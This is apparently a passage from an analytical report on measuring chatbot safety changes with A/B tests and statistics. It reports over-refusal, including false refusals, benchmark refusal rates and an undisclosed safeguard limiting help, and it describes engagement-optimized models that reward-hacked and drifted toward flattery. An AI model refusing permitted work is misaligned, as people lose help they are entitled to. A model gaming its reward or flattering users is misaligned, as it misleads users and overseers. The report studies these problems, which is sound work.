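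The claim about targeting has less support. In the Claude data, disempowerment potential rose steadily with signs of user vulnerability. The model could have learned to exploit vulnerable people, but the same pattern would appear if it treated everyone alike and people in a crisis asked more often for validation or for decisions to be made for them, as they may do. None of these later studies shows that a deployed model has learned to single out vulnerable users.

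### Fifteen versions of Meta's characters

Meta's report is unusually open about what happens when a company makes engagement the goal. The team built 15 versions of its model, seven before the public launch in July 2024 and eight between then and April 2025. It defined its goal as raising two metrics, which it calls engagement breadth and engagement depth:

$$\text{breadth}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bar{Y}_i \qquad\qquad \text{depth}=\frac{\sum_i S_i}{\sum_i A_i}$$

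Here $n$ is the number of users in a group and $\bar{Y}_i$ is the share of periods in the test week in which user $i$ engaged with the characters. $S_i$ is that user's total engagement, and $A_i$ is 1 if the user engaged at all and 0 otherwise. Breadth measures how regularly people use the product, and depth measures how much the active users use it. The depth comparison is biased if a new version changes who is active. Meta does not say whether $S_i$ counts messages, minutes or something else.

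Seven of the eight versions released after launch raised engagement in their seven-day A/B tests. Version 14 had the largest gain in breadth, 8.8%, and raised depth by 11.2%. Version 11 raised breadth by 4.5% and depth by 18.2%. The largest gain in depth for any version was 19.4%.

These tests were only the last step. Annotators first compared pairs of replies and marked the more engaging one. Engineers used these choices to train a reward model to predict which reply annotators would find more engaging, then used its scores as the reward in reinforcement learning. After each release, the team collected new conversations and repeated the process.

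Version 12 was the exception. On prompts from user traffic, the reward model scored its replies above the previous version's 70.7% of the time. Successful versions had usually won between 50% and 65% of these comparisons. On prompts from internal testers, version 12's win rate was only 43.7%. Among live users, breadth barely changed (+0.05%) and depth fell by 2.9%. The team concluded that training had exploited errors in the reward model. From then on, it treated a win rate above 65%, or a wide gap between the two win rates, as a warning. Versions 13 to 15 raised engagement again.

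Version 12 looked excellent offline, but people did not want to use it. The A/B test caught this only because engagement failed to rise. If training had overshot toward something people find hard to resist, both the reward model's scores and the live metrics would have looked good, and the team would have recorded a success. Emoji use, for instance, had shot up in both version 11 and version 12. Version 11 had one of the largest gains in depth of the series. The team describes cutting emoji use back after version 12, when engagement had also suffered.

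Meta checked safety separately from engagement. Classifiers screened characters, prompts and replies, and people reviewed characters that were reported or hard to classify. A new model could go live only after passing automated tests and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behavior. These checks are designed to stop unacceptable content, so they might not detect that a user has stopped seeing friends if all of the character's messages are acceptable.

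The report contains no measure of user well-being, although Meta says its characters serve "entertainment, social connections and well-being". The response metrics it lists as most significant cover length, formatting, emoji, tone, refusals and obedience to instructions, but not sycophancy or emotional reliance, so some of the reported improvements are hard to interpret. Between the first and last versions, the share of replies with positive sentiment rose from about 45% to 60%, and the share that graders called cooperative rose from under 60% to over 80%. The characters may have become better company or just more flattering. The difference could matter a great deal in romantic roleplay, which is one of Meta's categories of use.

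### Does A/B testing itself select for retention?

Meta deliberately trained its models toward engagement. After OpenAI bought Statsig, one commentator argued online that A/B testing can also push models toward engagement, even when nobody trains them for it. Each update changes a model's behavior in many small ways, some of them accidental. If a company releases only the updates that raise retention, it keeps the accidental changes that raise retention and discards the others, much as in natural selection.

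A simple model shows how large this effect could be. Suppose an update changes retention by $R = U + F$, where $U$ comes from being more or less useful and $F$ from being more or less flattering. The two are independent, vary around zero in bell curves with standard deviations $\sigma_U$ and $\sigma_F$, and the company releases every update for which $R$ is positive. The average change due to flattery among the released updates is then

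$$E[F \mid R>0]=\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\cdot\frac{\sigma_F^2}{\sqrt{\sigma_U^2+\sigma_F^2}}$$

If flattery and usefulness have equal standard deviations, each release adds about 0.56 standard deviations of each. If flattery's standard deviation is only a third as large, each release adds about 0.25 of that smaller standard deviation. Flattery builds up across releases even though nobody wanted it. Noise in the test slows this buildup, as would any other check that blocks flattering models.

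The commentator conceded that selection through A/B tests is weak. A decision to release or reject an update carries at most one bit of information, far less than a model learns in training, and the commentator did not think A/B tests had played a major role in shaping models so far. That seems right for a company that tests one finished update at a time. Selection is stronger when engineers build many versions and pick the one users prefer, as OpenAI did with HH. The concession also doesn't apply to a system like Meta's, where the team also trains the model toward engagement between tests.

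### Telling useful engagement from harmful engagement

But by the same formula, a company that selects for retention mostly gets usefulness if usefulness varies much more than flattery does. That condition is plausible for many kinds of work. People who keep returning to a coding assistant, for example, probably do so because its code works. Software development made up about 40% of the Claude conversations that Sharma and colleagues studied, and fewer than 1% of those software conversations had moderate or severe disempowerment potential.

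Some of Meta's gains look like this too. The share of user prompts that its characters wrongly refused fell from over 20% in early versions to under 5%, and people have good reason to use a chatbot more when it stops refusing harmless requests. Letting users ask for pictures raised breadth by 1.7%, which is not obviously a problem either. Likewise, a drop in use after a company adds a safety restriction may be the first sign of false refusals, and a company that ignored usage altogether could miss it.

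So a change in usage can't be interpreted without other evidence, such as which conversations and users it comes from. About 8% of Claude conversations on relationships and lifestyle, and about 5% of those on health, had moderate or severe disempowerment potential. An increase in return visits is reassuring if it comes mostly from people writing code or translating documents. If it comes mostly from people having long personal conversations, or from a small group of very heavy users, someone should read a sample of these users' conversations before the release.

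Timing within the conversation also helps. De Freitas and colleagues found explicit goodbyes in 11.5% of conversations on Flourish and 23.2% on Cleverbot, an older chatbot, using only a list of 60 common phrases. A company could search its own logs the same way and count the messages users send after saying goodbye. There is no obvious reason why a more useful model would raise that number. The company could also survey people who stayed about whether they had enjoyed it, since the teaser made people curious without making them enjoy the chat more.

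The most direct evidence of flattery is in the chatbot's replies. Graders can take disputes in which independent people judged the user to be in the wrong and check how often each version sides with the user. If ratings rise but this rate stays flat, the new version is probably better in some other way. If both rise, the higher ratings are poor evidence of quality.

A drop in use needs a similar investigation. In the router example, flagged users who got the cautious model came back less often. The lab could have graders read a random sample of conversations from flagged users who did not return, in both groups, because some people in the control group will also have left. If the extra departures in the treatment group are mostly novelists who reworded the same request several times and gave up, the classifier is raising false alarms and the lab should fix it. If they are mostly people in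 real distress who ended by saying they were going to call a sister, the drop in return visits is no reason to remove the router. If those people instead ended by saying that the chatbot had suddenly turned cold, the classifier was right about them, but the cautious model needs work.

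## How should the metrics for a safety change be designed?

In the router example, the lab saw return visits fall and then had to work out what that meant. The decision would have been easier if the lab had decided before the test how large a fall would stop the release and which other results would count for or against the router.

### Why "no significant decline" is a weak guardrail

The simplest rule for a guardrail metric is to release a change unless the A/B test finds a statistically significant decline. Spotify's *Lesson 1*, a tutorial for users of its testing software, calls this an inferiority test. A team can pass it by collecting too little data. Suppose the lab tests the router with 1,000 flagged users per group, and 57% of those with the router return the following week, compared with 60% of those without it. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −7.3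 to +1.3 percentage points. Because the interval includes zero, the router passes, although it may be driving away as many as one flagged user in fourteen.

A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof. The lab first picks a margin $M$, the largest loss it would accept. Let $\delta$ be the true effect of the change, treatment minus control, on a metric where higher is better. The two hypotheses are

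$$H_0:\ \delta\le -M \qquad\qquad H_1:\ \delta>-M$$

The test starts from the assumption that the change does unacceptable damage ($H_0$), and the change passes only if the data are strong enough to reject that assumption. In practice, the lab takes the estimated effect $\hat\delta$, subtracts an allowance for bad luck, and checks whether the result is still above the margin:

$$\hat\delta - z_{1-\alpha}\cdot SE > -M$$

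$\alpha$ is the accepted risk of passing a change that is as bad as the margin. For a one-sided test at 5%, $z_{1-\alpha}$ is 1.645. In the small router test, the left side is about −6.6 points, so the router fails unless the lab is willing to lose about 6.6 points of weekly returns. Under this rule, having too little data makes a change less likely to pass.

In an inferiority test, missing real damage is a false negative, so its likelihood depends on the sample size. In a non-inferiority test, the same mistake is a false positive, which the lab limits to 5% whatever the sample size.

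A non-inferiority test protects users only if its guardrail measures harm to users. If the guardrail for a safety router is return visits, the lab has to prove that the router does not drive people away before releasing it, and a small or noisy test will block the release. When a lab loosens a restriction, the success metric may be fewer false refusals, but the important margin is the allowed increase in harmful replies.

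### Spotify's decision rule

A real experiment has several metrics, so the company needs a rule for combining them. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) describes Spotify's rule, which sorts metrics into four types, shown here for the router example.

| Type of metric | Null hypothesis | Needed for release | Router example |
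|---|---|---|---|
| Success | $\delta\le 0$ (no improvement) | Reject it for at least one metric | Share of replies to flagged users that follow the guidelines |
| Guardrail | $\delta\le -M$ (unacceptable loss) | Reject it for every metric | Return visits in the following week |
| Deterioration | $\delta\ge 0$ (no loss) | Reject it for no metric | Both of the above, plus the share of users without a crash |
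| Quality | The experiment is sound | Reject it for no test | Group sizes match the planned split |

Analysts usually correct for multiple tests by making each one stricter. Schultzberg and colleagues show that guardrail metrics don't need this. Suppose the router really does cost more return visits than the margin allows. The lab will release it only if that particular test passes by mistake, which happens at most 5% of the time. Adding more guardrails cannot raise that probability, because each one is a further test that the router has to pass:

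$$\Pr(\text{all guardrails pass})\le \min_j \Pr(\text{guardrail } j \text{ passes})\le \alpha$$

Success metrics do need the correction for multiple testing. Improving one of them is enough for release, so with $S$ success metrics a useless change has $S$ chances to show a false improvement. Spotify therefore tests each at $\alpha/S$.

Adding guardrails lowers power, because a harmless change has to pass every one and can fail any of them by chance. If the metrics are independent and each test has 80% power, a harmless change passes five guardrails with probability $0.8^5$, or 33%, and ten with probability 11%. Schultzberg and colleagues found that the literature on online experiments had not discussed this. They divide the accepted risk of missing a good change, $\beta$, among the tests. With $G$ guardrails, each test gets a miss rate of $\beta/(G+1)$, where the extra 1 is for the success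 metrics. The whole decision then has at least the intended power, however the metrics are correlated. Deterioration and quality tests can also stop a good change by chance, but in a blog summary of the paper, *Risk-Aware Product Decisions in A/B Tests with Multiple Metrics*, Spotify calls their effect on the correction negligible at common settings.

Spotify's rule also tests every guardrail metric for deterioration, so a change can stay within its margin and still fail because the loss is clearly greater than zero. This is sensible for most product changes, which aren't supposed to make any guardrail metric worse, but it suits safety restrictions badly. A restriction often will reduce usage, and with enough users even a drop of a tenth of a point becomes statistically significant. If a lab has decided to accept a drop of up to half a point in return visits from the router, it should not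 also test return visits for deterioration. Otherwise, in a large enough experiment, the router will fail because of a loss that the lab had already accepted.

### How many users the router test needs

Suppose 60% of flagged users return each week, and the lab sets a margin of 0.5 percentage points, a one-sided significance level of 5% and 80% power. Spotify's framework calculates power on the assumption that the change has no effect on the guardrail. In that case the estimate will be better than −0.842 standard errors 80% of the time. To pass, it also has to clear the margin by 1.645 standard errors. Both conditions fit only if the margin is at least 2.487 standard errors wide, so the standard error can be no more than 0.2 points. With $n$ users in each group and a return rate of $p$, that gives

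$$n=\frac{(z_{1-\alpha}+z_{1-\beta})^2\cdot 2p(1-p)}{M^2}=\frac{(1.645+0.842)^2\times 2\times 0.6\times 0.4}{0.005^2}\approx 119{,}000$$

If the lab has one success metric and three guardrails, four tests must all pass. The 20% risk of missing a good change becomes 5% for each test, and the 0.842 becomes 1.645:

$$n=\frac{(1.645+1.645)^2\times 0.48}{0.005^2}\approx 208{,}000$$

These sample sizes count only flagged users. If the classifier flags 1% of accounts during the test, the lab needs almost 12 million accounts in each group for the single guardrail and about 21 million for all four tests. It could avoid this by measuring return visits across all accounts, but the margin would then offer almost no protection. Because the router can affect only the flagged 1%, a fall of half a point across all accounts would mean a fall of 50 points among flagged users.

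The assumption of no effect is also optimistic for a restriction. Suppose the router actually lowers return visits by 0.2 points, well within the margin. With 119,000 flagged users per group, it would pass only about 44% of the time. Restoring 80% power would take about 330,000 per group. A lab that uses the standard calculation will therefore reject more than half of the restrictions that cause this small, acceptable reduction, and will probably report each one as having failed a guardrail.

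### What to measure

The router's success metric is still the prevalence of harmful replies to flagged users. The lab should not tell the graders which model wrote a reply, though the cautious model's style may give it away. This metric misses people whose distress the classifier did not detect, so the lab should also grade some unflagged conversations. It misses any harm that the guidelines don't define, as OpenAI's checks missed sycophancy. And it covers only what the chatbot wrote, not what the person did next. (Harmful replies may also be too rare for an A/B test of ordinary size to measure, a problem for the next section.)

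A restriction can score very well on that metric by refusing nearly everything, so the lab also needs to count false refusals in ordinary traffic. For the router, these include false alarms such as the novelist's suicide scene. The simplest method is to search replies for phrases such as "I cannot". *Look Before You Steer* (2026), a study of how to adjust the internal features of language models, used such a counter and compared it with an independent judge on 160 replies. The replies it flagged were usually refusals, but it missed softer ones, such as a reply that called a request harmful without saying no. A safety change that taught the model to decline more politely could therefore lower the count without lowering the number of refusals.

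Some restrictions weaken answers without producing a refusal, so neither a refusal counter nor a user survey would reliably detect them. In June 2026, Fortune (2026) reported on a safeguard in Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 that, without telling users, limited the model's help with developing frontier AI models. Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, and later apologized and made it visible. To measure such effects, a lab has to log every time a restriction acts and have graders decide which cases were mistakes.

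An average over all traffic also doesn't show which users are refused most. *GlobeBench* (2026), a benchmark of how well language models can simulate environments in text, recorded 3,696 refusals, all from four Claude models. Claude Fable 5 refused 80% of the items and Claude Opus 5 refused 64%, while the newer Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 each refused about 41%. The stated reason for more than 99% of the refusals was a restriction on cyber content. Whether or not each refusal was justified, someone doing this kind of work would find Fable 5 close to useless, and a company looking at its overall refusal rate would hardly notice. So the lab should set a margin for the groups most likely to trigger the restriction, as well as for all users.

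Task completion, the share of conversations in which people accomplish what they came to do, catches failures that contain no refusal. Refused requests should also count as failures. If *GlobeBench* had left refusals out of the denominator, Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 would have scored almost the same, 44.2% and 44.9%, even though Opus 5 refused far more. Task completion misses harm caused by completing the task, such as writing an angry message that the user later regrets sending. It is also an awkward metric for the router, since a person in distress may not have come with a task. Graders who read only the transcript can't know whether the code ran or the advice worked.

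The lab can ask users a week or a month later whether the chatbot helped. The delay reduces the influence of flattering replies on users' answers, but the Claude conversations suggested that it catches regretted messages better than false beliefs that people still hold. The users who were hurt most may not answer. If the router changes who answers, the two groups of respondents are no longer comparable, even though the lab assigned the original groups at random. The results also arrive too late to decide a two-week test, so they are better suited to reviewing the decision afterward.

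### Anthropic's figures for added refusals

Anthropic has published more figures than most companies on how much its safeguards inconvenience ordinary users. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes small models that screen conversations for help with chemical, biological and other weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes their replacement. Later figures come from Anthropic's launch post for Claude Fable 5, *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) and the *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1. When a classifier fires on Fable 5, a less capable model answers instead, which Anthropic calls a fallback. This makes Fable 5 the most similar of these systems to the router.

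| Published | Safeguard | What Anthropic measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | First weapons classifiers | Added refusals in 5,000 random Claude.ai conversations | 0.38 percentage points |
| January 2026 | Replacement classifiers | Flags on production traffic | 0.05% |
| June 2026 | Fable 5 at launch | Sessions in which safeguards triggered | Under 5% on average |
| August 2026 | Fable 5's rewritten biology classifier | Biology fallbacks | Down about 85% |
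| September 2026 | Fable 5.1 | False positives | Fewer than Fable 5 at launch; no rate given |

The first figure amounts to about 19 conversations out of 5,000, so the true rate could easily have been 0.2% or 0.5%. At the newer rate of 0.05%, a sample of that size would contain two or three flags, far too few to measure a further improvement. Cunningham and colleagues obtained the newer figure through a shadow deployment, in which the classifiers ran on real traffic without blocking anything. That figure includes correct flags, so the rate of false refusals must be lower.

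Part of the improvement comes from a two-stage design that could also be used in the router. A classifier that uses little computing power screens everything and passes suspicious exchanges to a more accurate one, which makes the decision. A false alarm at the first stage therefore adds computing time instead of causing a refusal. In an earlier version of the system, about 10% of traffic reached the second stage.

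Fable 5's 5% is a share of sessions, so it is not directly comparable with 0.05% of exchanges. A classifier that flagged 0.05% of exchanges at random would flag about 1% of sessions that were 20 exchanges long. Fable 5's safeguards also cover more subjects, and Anthropic deliberately made them strict. It launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked because it judged that help with a biological weapon could be catastrophic. A lab should choose the unit (message, session or user) before the test and keep it, or a change of unit can be mistaken for an improvement.

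The definition of a false positive needs the same care. Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, and it calls this band a safety margin (unrelated to the margin in a non-inferiority test). In August, Anthropic called blocked requests in this band false positives. In September, it defined false positives as uses that the classifier "is not intended to block", which seems to exclude requests it blocks on purpose. Under the second definition, a company could lower its count just by widening the band.

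It is harder to tell what the August change did to safety, because Anthropic gave a number only for what improved. It reported that biology fallbacks fell by 85%, but said only that the new classifier still "generally" fired on harmful and dual-use research requests. It had also quantified only the improvement in June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a new cyber classifier blocked a reported method of bypassing the safeguards in more than 99% of cases, but it also flagged more harmless coding and debugging requests. Anthropic did not publish how many more.

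*ARGUS* (2026), which describes a system for screening advertisements, reports both missed violations and false positives from a live A/B test. Human experts rechecked the ads and found that 35.2% fewer violations got through than in the control group. Professional auditors put the false positive rate at 0.32%, lower than before. A chatbot company could publish the same two measures, although a conversation about suicide is harder to judge than an ad.

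### Setting the margin

A lab can use statistics to calculate how many users a margin requires, but not to decide how much harm or inconvenience is acceptable. Spotify advises its customers to consider both what loss the business could accept and what loss the experiment could detect. The danger is that a lab will set its margin by the second alone. Halving the router's margin to 0.25 points would quadruple the sample, to about 475,000 flagged users per group. A lab that can find only 30,000 per group could test for a margin of one point at best, and may be tempted to decide that one point is acceptable. If one point is too much, the lab should run the test for longer or admit that the experiment cannot settle the question.

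A margin is easier to judge when it is converted into a number of people. Half a percentage point of 119,000 flagged users, for example, is about 600 who do not come back. For rare harms, a margin in percentage points can be far too loose. If 0.1% of a chatbot's replies foster dependence, a margin of 0.5 points would allow a warmer model to reach 0.6%, six times the current rate. A relative margin, such as no more than a tenth above the current rate, makes more sense, though it requires a much larger sample.

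*Decision Support for Marketplace Policies under Incomplete Evidence* (2026), a paper on choosing rules for online advertising markets, sets a maximum tolerated loss for each guardrail. In one case, a policy must keep at least 97% of the current value, defined as clicks plus ten times conversions. The paper's rule reduces the estimated gain to allow for chance but compares the guardrail estimates directly with their limits, so a policy whose true loss was exactly 3% would pass that guardrail about half the time. This is tolerable for choosing candidates for further analysis, which is how the paper uses the rule, but too lenient for deciding whether to release a chatbot change when the guardrail measures harmful replies.

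The lab has to fix the margin before the data arrive because any result can pass some margin. In the earlier invented test with 100,000 users per group, return visits fell by half a point, and the lower confidence limit for a one-sided test is −0.86 points. The change fails with a margin of 0.5 points and passes with a margin of 1, and someone who has seen the result could make a reasonable case for either margin. If the margin is chosen that way, the 5% error rate no longer holds. The lab also has to fix other choices in advance if they could change the result, such as who counts as flagged, how long the test runs and which instructions the graders follow.

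Even a reasonable margin can let losses accumulate over a series of releases. If ten updates in a row each lose 0.3 points and pass a test with a margin of 0.5, the product ends up three points worse. *AutoLR* (2026), a report on using AI agents to develop recommender systems, describes a related problem called the KEEP ratchet, in which candidates that won by luck became the new baseline and the apparent progress could not be reproduced. For safety metrics, the lab should compare each new version with a fixed older one as well as with its immediate predecessor.

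### Blocking, escalating and pricing

A company can respond to a failed guardrail by blocking the release automatically, sending the decision to people for review, or weighing the loss against the gains in a combined score. *AgentX* (2026), a report from the Chinese video company Kuaishou, describes a system that uses all three. Its AI agents propose changes to the recommendation algorithm, write the code and run the A/B tests. In three weeks, 374 ideas led to 10 changes fit for release.

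In AgentX, a severe deterioration in a metric blocks a change, while a moderate one sends it to human reviewers, who can still approve it if the gain is large enough. Some metrics are only for observation. The agents also calculate an "exchange score" that combines several business goals into one number, so a fall in one metric does not by itself stop a change. Kuaishou's team adopted this approach because, with strict limits on many separate metrics, noise would cause good changes to be rejected. Schultzberg and colleagues address the same problem by increasing statistical power. The agents then give a verdict of keep, extend or discard.

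Weighting metrics against each other in a combined score works reasonably well when the things being traded are similar. A chatbot company can decide how many seconds of delay to accept for a better answer, or how many false alarms from the router to accept for each harmful reply it prevents. Schultzberg and colleagues object that a combined score takes long research and broad agreement within the company, and that people running experiments may not understand their own results. The problem is worse with serious harm, because enough growth can offset any amount of it. Suppose a score treats one harmful reply as equal to 100 lost weekly users. A warmer model that brings back 600 more users could then produce five more harmful replies and still score higher.

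For chatbots, it would be sensible to reserve automatic blocks for a few severe harms, such as giving a suicidal user information about methods. Each additional block makes it harder for a good change to pass, and people who see blocks triggered by chance will learn to override them. Return visits belong in the middle tier when the change is a restriction, because someone has to read conversations to interpret a fall. But the value of review depends on the reviewers' freedom to reject a change. OpenAI's testers had doubts about HH, and the company released it anyway. A later section discusses who should hold the veto. The later survey can be an observation metric, since its results arrive after the decision.

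### Looking at the results early

Engineers usually look at the data before a test ends, and they should when a change is harmful. But the 5% error rate applies only to a single look at a sample size fixed in advance. Suppose the router's true effect on the guardrail metric is exactly at the margin, and the lab checks ten times at even intervals and releases the router the first time the test passes. The probability of a mistaken pass rises from 5% to more than one in six, because each check is another chance for random variation to produce a passing result. Kuaishou's "extend" verdict creates the same problem if the agents extend only tests with disappointing results and then apply the same threshold again.

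Sequential methods correct for this. The simplest divides the 5% evenly among the planned looks, so each of five looks uses a 1% threshold. In the router example, that would raise the required sample from 119,000 to as many as 193,000 flagged users per group. Group sequential designs, which clinical trials have long used, need less data because they account for the fact that successive looks share most of their observations. Many start with a very strict threshold and relax it toward the end. Another option is a confidence sequence, a series of intervals wide enough that they are all valid simultaneously. This lets the lab look whenever it likes, but the intervals are wider than an ordinary confidence interval from the same sample size.

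The lab can also check for one kind of result more often than for the other. Schultzberg and colleagues prove that extra tests for deterioration can only reduce the chance of releasing a bad change. Engineers testing a warmer tone can therefore check for harmful replies every day and stop at the first bad sign, provided they wait until the planned end to decide on release. They will sometimes stop a harmless change by chance. With the router, a false alarm from daily checks of return visits would lead the lab to switch off a protection for people in distress. Even if the router had no effect on return visits, ten uncorrected checks would give the lab a more than one-in-six chance of seeing a significant fall.

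## Can a live experiment detect rare harms?

Return visits are easy to measure because most users come back, but the replies that a safety router should prevent are far rarer. An A/B test of ordinary size may reveal that such replies have tripled, but detecting a 20% increase takes a very large number of users. So when a company reports that it saw no increase in harm, that can be strong evidence or almost none, depending on how many cases it counted.

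### How common the relevant conversations are

In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), the company estimated how often ChatGPT users show signs of three kinds of trouble.

| Sign | Share of users active in a given week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

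For suicide, the share of users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also covers implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. Some people appear in more than one row.

To make these estimates, OpenAI wrote detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, describing such conversations and good and bad replies to them. Outside mental health experts reviewed the definitions, and a detection system flagged matching conversations. OpenAI had to trade precision, the share of flagged conversations that are a real concern, against recall, the share of concerning conversations that the system finds. It accepted some false alarms to get useful recall. It called the figures initial and warned that they could change materially as its definitions and methods improve. It gave no uncertainty intervals for the figures and no error rates for the detection system.

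These figures describe what users write, not how often ChatGPT answers badly. Suppose that 5% of replies to messages with signs of suicidal thinking break the lab's guidelines. Those failures would make up 0.0025% of all replies, or one in 40,000. At the same failure rate, bad replies to messages with signs of psychosis or mania would make up one in 200,000.

### How many users a test needs

The sample-size formula resembles the one for the router's return visits, except that the lab now wants to detect a change in either direction. Let $p$ be the current rate and $r$ the relative change to detect, so that the difference between the groups is $rp$. The number of users in each group is

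$$n=\frac{(z_{1-\alpha/2}+z_{1-\beta})^2\cdot 2p(1-p)}{(rp)^2}$$

With two-sided 5% significance and 80% power, the two $z$ values are 1.96 and 0.84. To detect a 20% change from a baseline of 0.15%, the lab needs

$$n\approx\frac{7.85\times 2\times 0.0015\times 0.9985}{0.0003^2}\approx 261{,}000$$

At a baseline of 0.01%, it needs about 3.9 million. (The formula uses the baseline rate for the variance in both groups. If the rate rises by 20%, the variance in the treatment group rises too, and the first figure becomes about 287,000.)

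For rare events, the formula simplifies to about $15.7/r^2$ events in each group, however rare the events are. For a 20% change, the lab needs about 390 events per group. If bad replies occur once in 40,000, collecting that many takes nearly 16 million replies per group.

Even 16 million may be too few, because replies to the same person are not independent. One long conversation that goes wrong can contain a dozen bad replies. Statisticians allow for this by multiplying the required sample size by a design effect, $1+(m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of relevant replies per person and $\rho$ is the correlation between them. With five replies per person and a correlation of 0.5, the lab needs three times as many replies. Running the test for longer helps less than the number of extra messages suggests, since many of them come from people already in the test.

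Large changes are much easier to detect. If a new model triples the rate of bad replies, the lab will probably notice with around 320,000 independent replies in the control group, enough to expect about eight bad ones there.

The same calculation gives encouraging results for the router. Suppose the classifier flags 1% of accounts, 5% of flagged users get a bad reply from the default model, and the router halves that share. Detecting this reduction would take about 900 flagged users per group, which requires 90,000 accounts per group. Detecting a 20% reduction would take about 7,500 flagged users per group, or 750,000 accounts. Analyzing only flagged users means graders read thousands of conversations instead of hundreds of thousands, but it does not reduce the number of accounts the test needs.

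A live test can often confirm that a strong restriction works. The 65–80% reductions that OpenAI claimed for its October 2025 update, for example, would be easy to detect. A live test is much worse at catching a modest safety loss from an update made for another reason, such as tone or speed. Companies release many such updates, and nobody running them expects the rate of bad replies to change.

### When the count is zero

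Sometimes graders read a sample from the new version and find no bad replies at all. The rule of three gives the highest rate that is still plausible. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no events in $n$ independent replies is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% and solving gives

$$p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

If the lab reads 10,000 replies from the new model and finds no harmful ones, it can be 95% confident only that the rate of harmful replies is below three in 10,000. If the old model's rate was one in 40,000, the new model's rate could be almost twelve times as high and still produce this result. The lab would have to read 120,000 replies and find no harmful ones before it could conclude, with the same confidence, that the new rate was no higher than the old one.

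### How grader errors hide a change

Companies can't have people read millions of replies, so a classifier or another language model grades most of them. Grading mistakes matter more as the harm gets rarer. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones.

Suppose 0.01% of replies are bad, and the grader catches 90% of bad replies (its sensitivity) and clears 99.9% of acceptable ones (its specificity). The table compares a million replies from the old version with a million from a new version that produces 20% more bad replies.

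| Per million replies | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Bad replies | 100 | 120 |
| Bad replies flagged | 90 | 108 |
| Acceptable replies flagged | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| All flags | 1,090 | 1,108 |

Only about 8% of the flags are correct, so the 20% rise in bad replies increases the number of flags by less than 2%. Detecting that increase would take about 53 million replies per group instead of 3.9 million.

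A larger sample would not help if the two versions cause false alarms at different rates. For example, if the new model writes more warmly about painful subjects, the grader might wrongly flag 0.12% of its acceptable replies instead of 0.10%. Flags would then rise by 18% even though the model had not become more harmful. A change of style could just as easily hide a real increase in harm.

In principle, the lab can correct for grader error. If $q$ is the flagged share, the true share is

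$$p=\frac{q-(1-\text{specificity})}{\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}-1}$$

But the correction requires an extremely precise measure of the grader's accuracy. If the lab believes the grader's specificity is 99.89% when it is really 99.90%, the estimated number of bad replies is slightly below zero.

Having people review the flagged conversations is more practical. For the old version's million replies, they would read 1,090 conversations. If they confirm 90% of the true cases and dismiss 95% of the false alarms, 81 correct flags and 50 wrong ones remain. A 20% increase in bad replies would then raise the number of remaining flags by about 12%, which is much closer to the real change. The review would not find the ten bad replies that the grader missed.

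Those assumptions about human readers may be optimistic. Clinicians who judged replies in serious mental health situations for OpenAI agreed with each other 71–77% of the time. The lab should have the same readers grade both groups in mixed order, so that a strict reader doesn't affect one group more than the other.

### The results in OpenAI's system cards

OpenAI was most open about these limits in the GPT-5.1 card, where it acknowledged wide error bars. The card gives results for two models in three areas, and OpenAI had high statistical confidence in only one of the six, the improvement in emotional reliance for GPT-5.1 Thinking. OpenAI planned to keep measuring after launch and to use the results to decide whether it needed to do more, such as route some conversations to safer models.

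Later cards include less information about uncertainty. For GPT-5.3 Instant, an update that also reduced caveats, OpenAI said only that it "did not observe an increase" in undesirable self-harm replies. It used nearly the same words for GPT-5.5 Instant and the August version of GPT-5.6, again without giving a confidence level or the number of conversations examined.

Meanwhile, the offline self-harm scores changed considerably. The table combines scores from OpenAI's May 2026 and August cards. Each score is the share of replies that comply with policy in conversations chosen to be difficult.

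| Model | Standard test, May card | Standard test, August card | Simulated users, August card |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 0.936 | – | – |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 0.884 | 0.846 | 0.816 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 0.878 | 0.844 | 0.839 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, May update | – | 0.875 | 0.852 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | – | 0.937 | 0.967 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (August) | – | 0.934 | 0.901 |

The failure rate on the standard test rose from 6.4% for GPT-5.2 Instant to 11.6% for GPT-5.3 Instant. OpenAI said it would investigate why the offline and online results differed. Two months later, OpenAI compared GPT-5.5 Instant with GPT-5.3 Instant and found no statistically significant difference in self-harm. This was accurate, but the comparison didn't show the earlier rise in failures because GPT-5.3 Instant had become the baseline. Scores recovered with the June update, but on the test with simulated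 users, GPT-5.6 Sol then lost about half of that update's gain.

Scores from different cards may not be directly comparable. GPT-5.3 Instant scored 0.884 in May and 0.846 in August on what appears to be the same test. OpenAI warns that its graders, datasets and policies change over time, and that it evaluates the latest versions of older models.

Offline tests can also be so small that a statistically insignificant drop in score offers little reassurance. The May card marks differences as significant using a McNemar test, which compares two models on the same conversations and counts only those that one passes and the other fails. The extremism score fell from a perfect 1.000 to 0.943, which OpenAI did not mark as significant. All of the extremism scores in the two cards fit a test of 53 conversations, though the real number could be a multiple of that. If it was 53, the new model failed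 three conversations that the old one had passed, and chance alone would produce a split at least that lopsided a quarter of the time.

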